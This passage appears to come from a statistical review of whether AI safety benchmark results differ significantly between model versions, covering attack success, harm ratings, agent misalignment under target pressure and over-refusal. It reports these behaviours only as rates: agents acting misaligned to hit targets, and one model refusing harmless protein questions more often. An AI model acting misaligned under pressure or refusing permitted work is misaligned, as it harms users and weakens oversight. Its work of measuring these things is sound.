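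The same task appears in several harnesses, so the task-harness combinations are not independent. For Qwen and Opus, the changes are too one-sided for this to matter. Opus ran in four harnesses, so its 227 improvements cover at least 57 different tasks, and its 7 deteriorations cover at most 7. For GPT, the least favourable counts, 77 and 26, give a chi-square of 25.3. Dividing this by four, as though the four harnesses provided no more information than one, gives 6.3, still above the cutoff of 3.84. All three improvements also remain significant after a Holm correction.

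The sizes of these improvements are less certain than their direction. While building the benchmark, Feng and colleagues aimed for tasks on which Qwen3.5-4B, a smaller relative of the older Qwen model, caused harm, so the older Qwen was likely to do badly on them. Settings also differed between versions: in one harness, Opus 4.6 ran without extended thinking and Opus 4.8 ran with it. Turning thinking on in that harness lowered Opus 4.8's harm rate per run from 27% to 23%, a small part of the 31-point improvement, although the temperature changed at the same time.

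### Four multimodal models and their successors

Ford and colleagues tested four models and their successors on 726 prompts. They report that the share of successful attacks rose by 8 percentage points for GPT and 10 for Claude, and fell by 7 for Pixtral and 5 for Qwen. They do not test whether these changes are statistically significant. They also report inconsistent figures for GPT-4o, whose attack success rate on text-only prompts is 4.3% in the main text but 30% in the appendix.

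The appendix includes a corrected comparison of all eight models, which finds significant differences between the two GPT versions and between the two Claude versions, but not between the Pixtral or Qwen versions. But its estimates match the paper's regression for refusals, not harm. GPT-4o's answers were labelled as standard refusals in 63% of ratings and GPT-5's in 0.4%, so a large difference in refusals is expected.

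The harm ratings give the strongest evidence of change for a different pair of families, Claude and Pixtral. When the published estimates are averaged over prompts with and without images, the log-odds of a higher harm rating rose by 0.72 from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 4.5 and fell by 0.61 from Pixtral 12B to Pixtral Large. The changes for GPT (+0.36) and Qwen (−0.34) were smaller. If each change has a standard error of about 0.24, the value reported for GPT, the Claude and Pixtral changes remain significant after a Holm correction for four tests, with adjusted p-values of about 0.01 and 0.04. GPT's average is small because, as described earlier, its ratings changed in opposite directions for prompts with and without images.

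These p-values are rough because of the convergence and rating problems described earlier. If the second panel of raters was stricter than the first and the regression did not capture the difference, all four successors would look more harmful than they are.

Researchers sometimes ignore the pairing in their data. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested three OpenAI models on the same 14 scenarios about psychological safety, five times each. It compared them with the Kruskal–Wallis test, which treats each model's 70 conversations as an independent sample. The paper could have used the pairing and accounted for the repeated runs by averaging each model's five scores for each scenario and applying the Friedman test, a version of Cochran's Q for ranked scores.

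### How far the counts can be trusted

The table shows how many differences remain significant after a Holm correction within each study. The p-values for Feng and colleagues and for Ford and colleagues are estimates from their published figures.

| Study and outcome | Version pairs | Test items | Survive Holm | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, misalignment rate | 9 | 40 scenarios | 2 | Both worse |
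| *RefusalBench*, refusals | 2 | 141 prompts | 1 | Worse (more over-refusal) |
| Feng and colleagues, verified harm | 3 | 212 tasks | 3 | All better |
| Ford and colleagues, harm ratings | 4 | 726 prompts | 2 | One better, one worse |

Four of the eight surviving differences are improvements and four are deteriorations. If severity replaces the misalignment rate in ODCV-Bench, the total is still eight, but five are improvements. Correcting across all 18 pairs at once would leave five or six differences, depending on how strongly results for the same task are correlated across harnesses.

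These studies used their own tests, usually difficult ones, rather than sampling from developers' reports, so eight out of 18 is not a reliable estimate of the share of published safety differences that would remain significant under a paired test. A different selection of benchmarks or families could easily have produced a very different share. None of the studies covers Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, the newer models in the system-card comparisons discussed earlier.

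Selective publication could distort the count in either direction. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, warns that neither academic papers on attacks nor developers' safety reports are an unbiased census. A researcher may find it easier to publish a surprising drop in safety than an unchanged rate, and a developer has an interest in showing improvement. Outside tests may also be scarce partly because developers discourage them. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies' terms of service restrict benchmarking or could deter outside evaluation.

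Many of the differences that were not significant may still be real. The intervals for ODCV-Bench imply that a change in rate had to be at least 12 to 24 points, depending on the comparison, to have an 80% chance of being detected, even before any correction. This range excludes Claude Opus, which hardly ever failed. Gemini's rate fell by 11.8 points, about a fifth of its old level. If that is the true change, the study had only about a 37% chance of detecting it. None of the seven non-significant changes shows that a model family stayed the same, except perhaps for Claude Opus, which went from one misaligned run to none.

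Differences that remain significant after correction in a small study are likely to be exaggerated. With GPT's standard error of 5.4 points, a change must measure about 14.9 points to pass the second step of the Holm correction, almost exactly what Li and colleagues observed. A true increase of 8 points could pass only if it measured nearly twice its true size in the sample.

Some differences are too small to attribute to a new version. *SafeStart* (2026) reran seven unchanged models on the same 472 harmful requests at temperature zero, and the harmful-response rate changed by up to 2.75 points between runs. ODCV-Bench ran each version only once per variant, so changes of 1.2 or 1.3 points, like those for Kimi and Claude Opus, could be run-to-run variation.

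Even for a single pair of versions, the size of the safety difference depends on the behaviour tested. In ODCV-Bench, which tests agents under pressure to hit a target, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 were almost equally safe, with one misaligned run between them. In *RefusalBench*, Opus 4.7 refused harmless questions about proteins more than twice as often as Opus 4.5.
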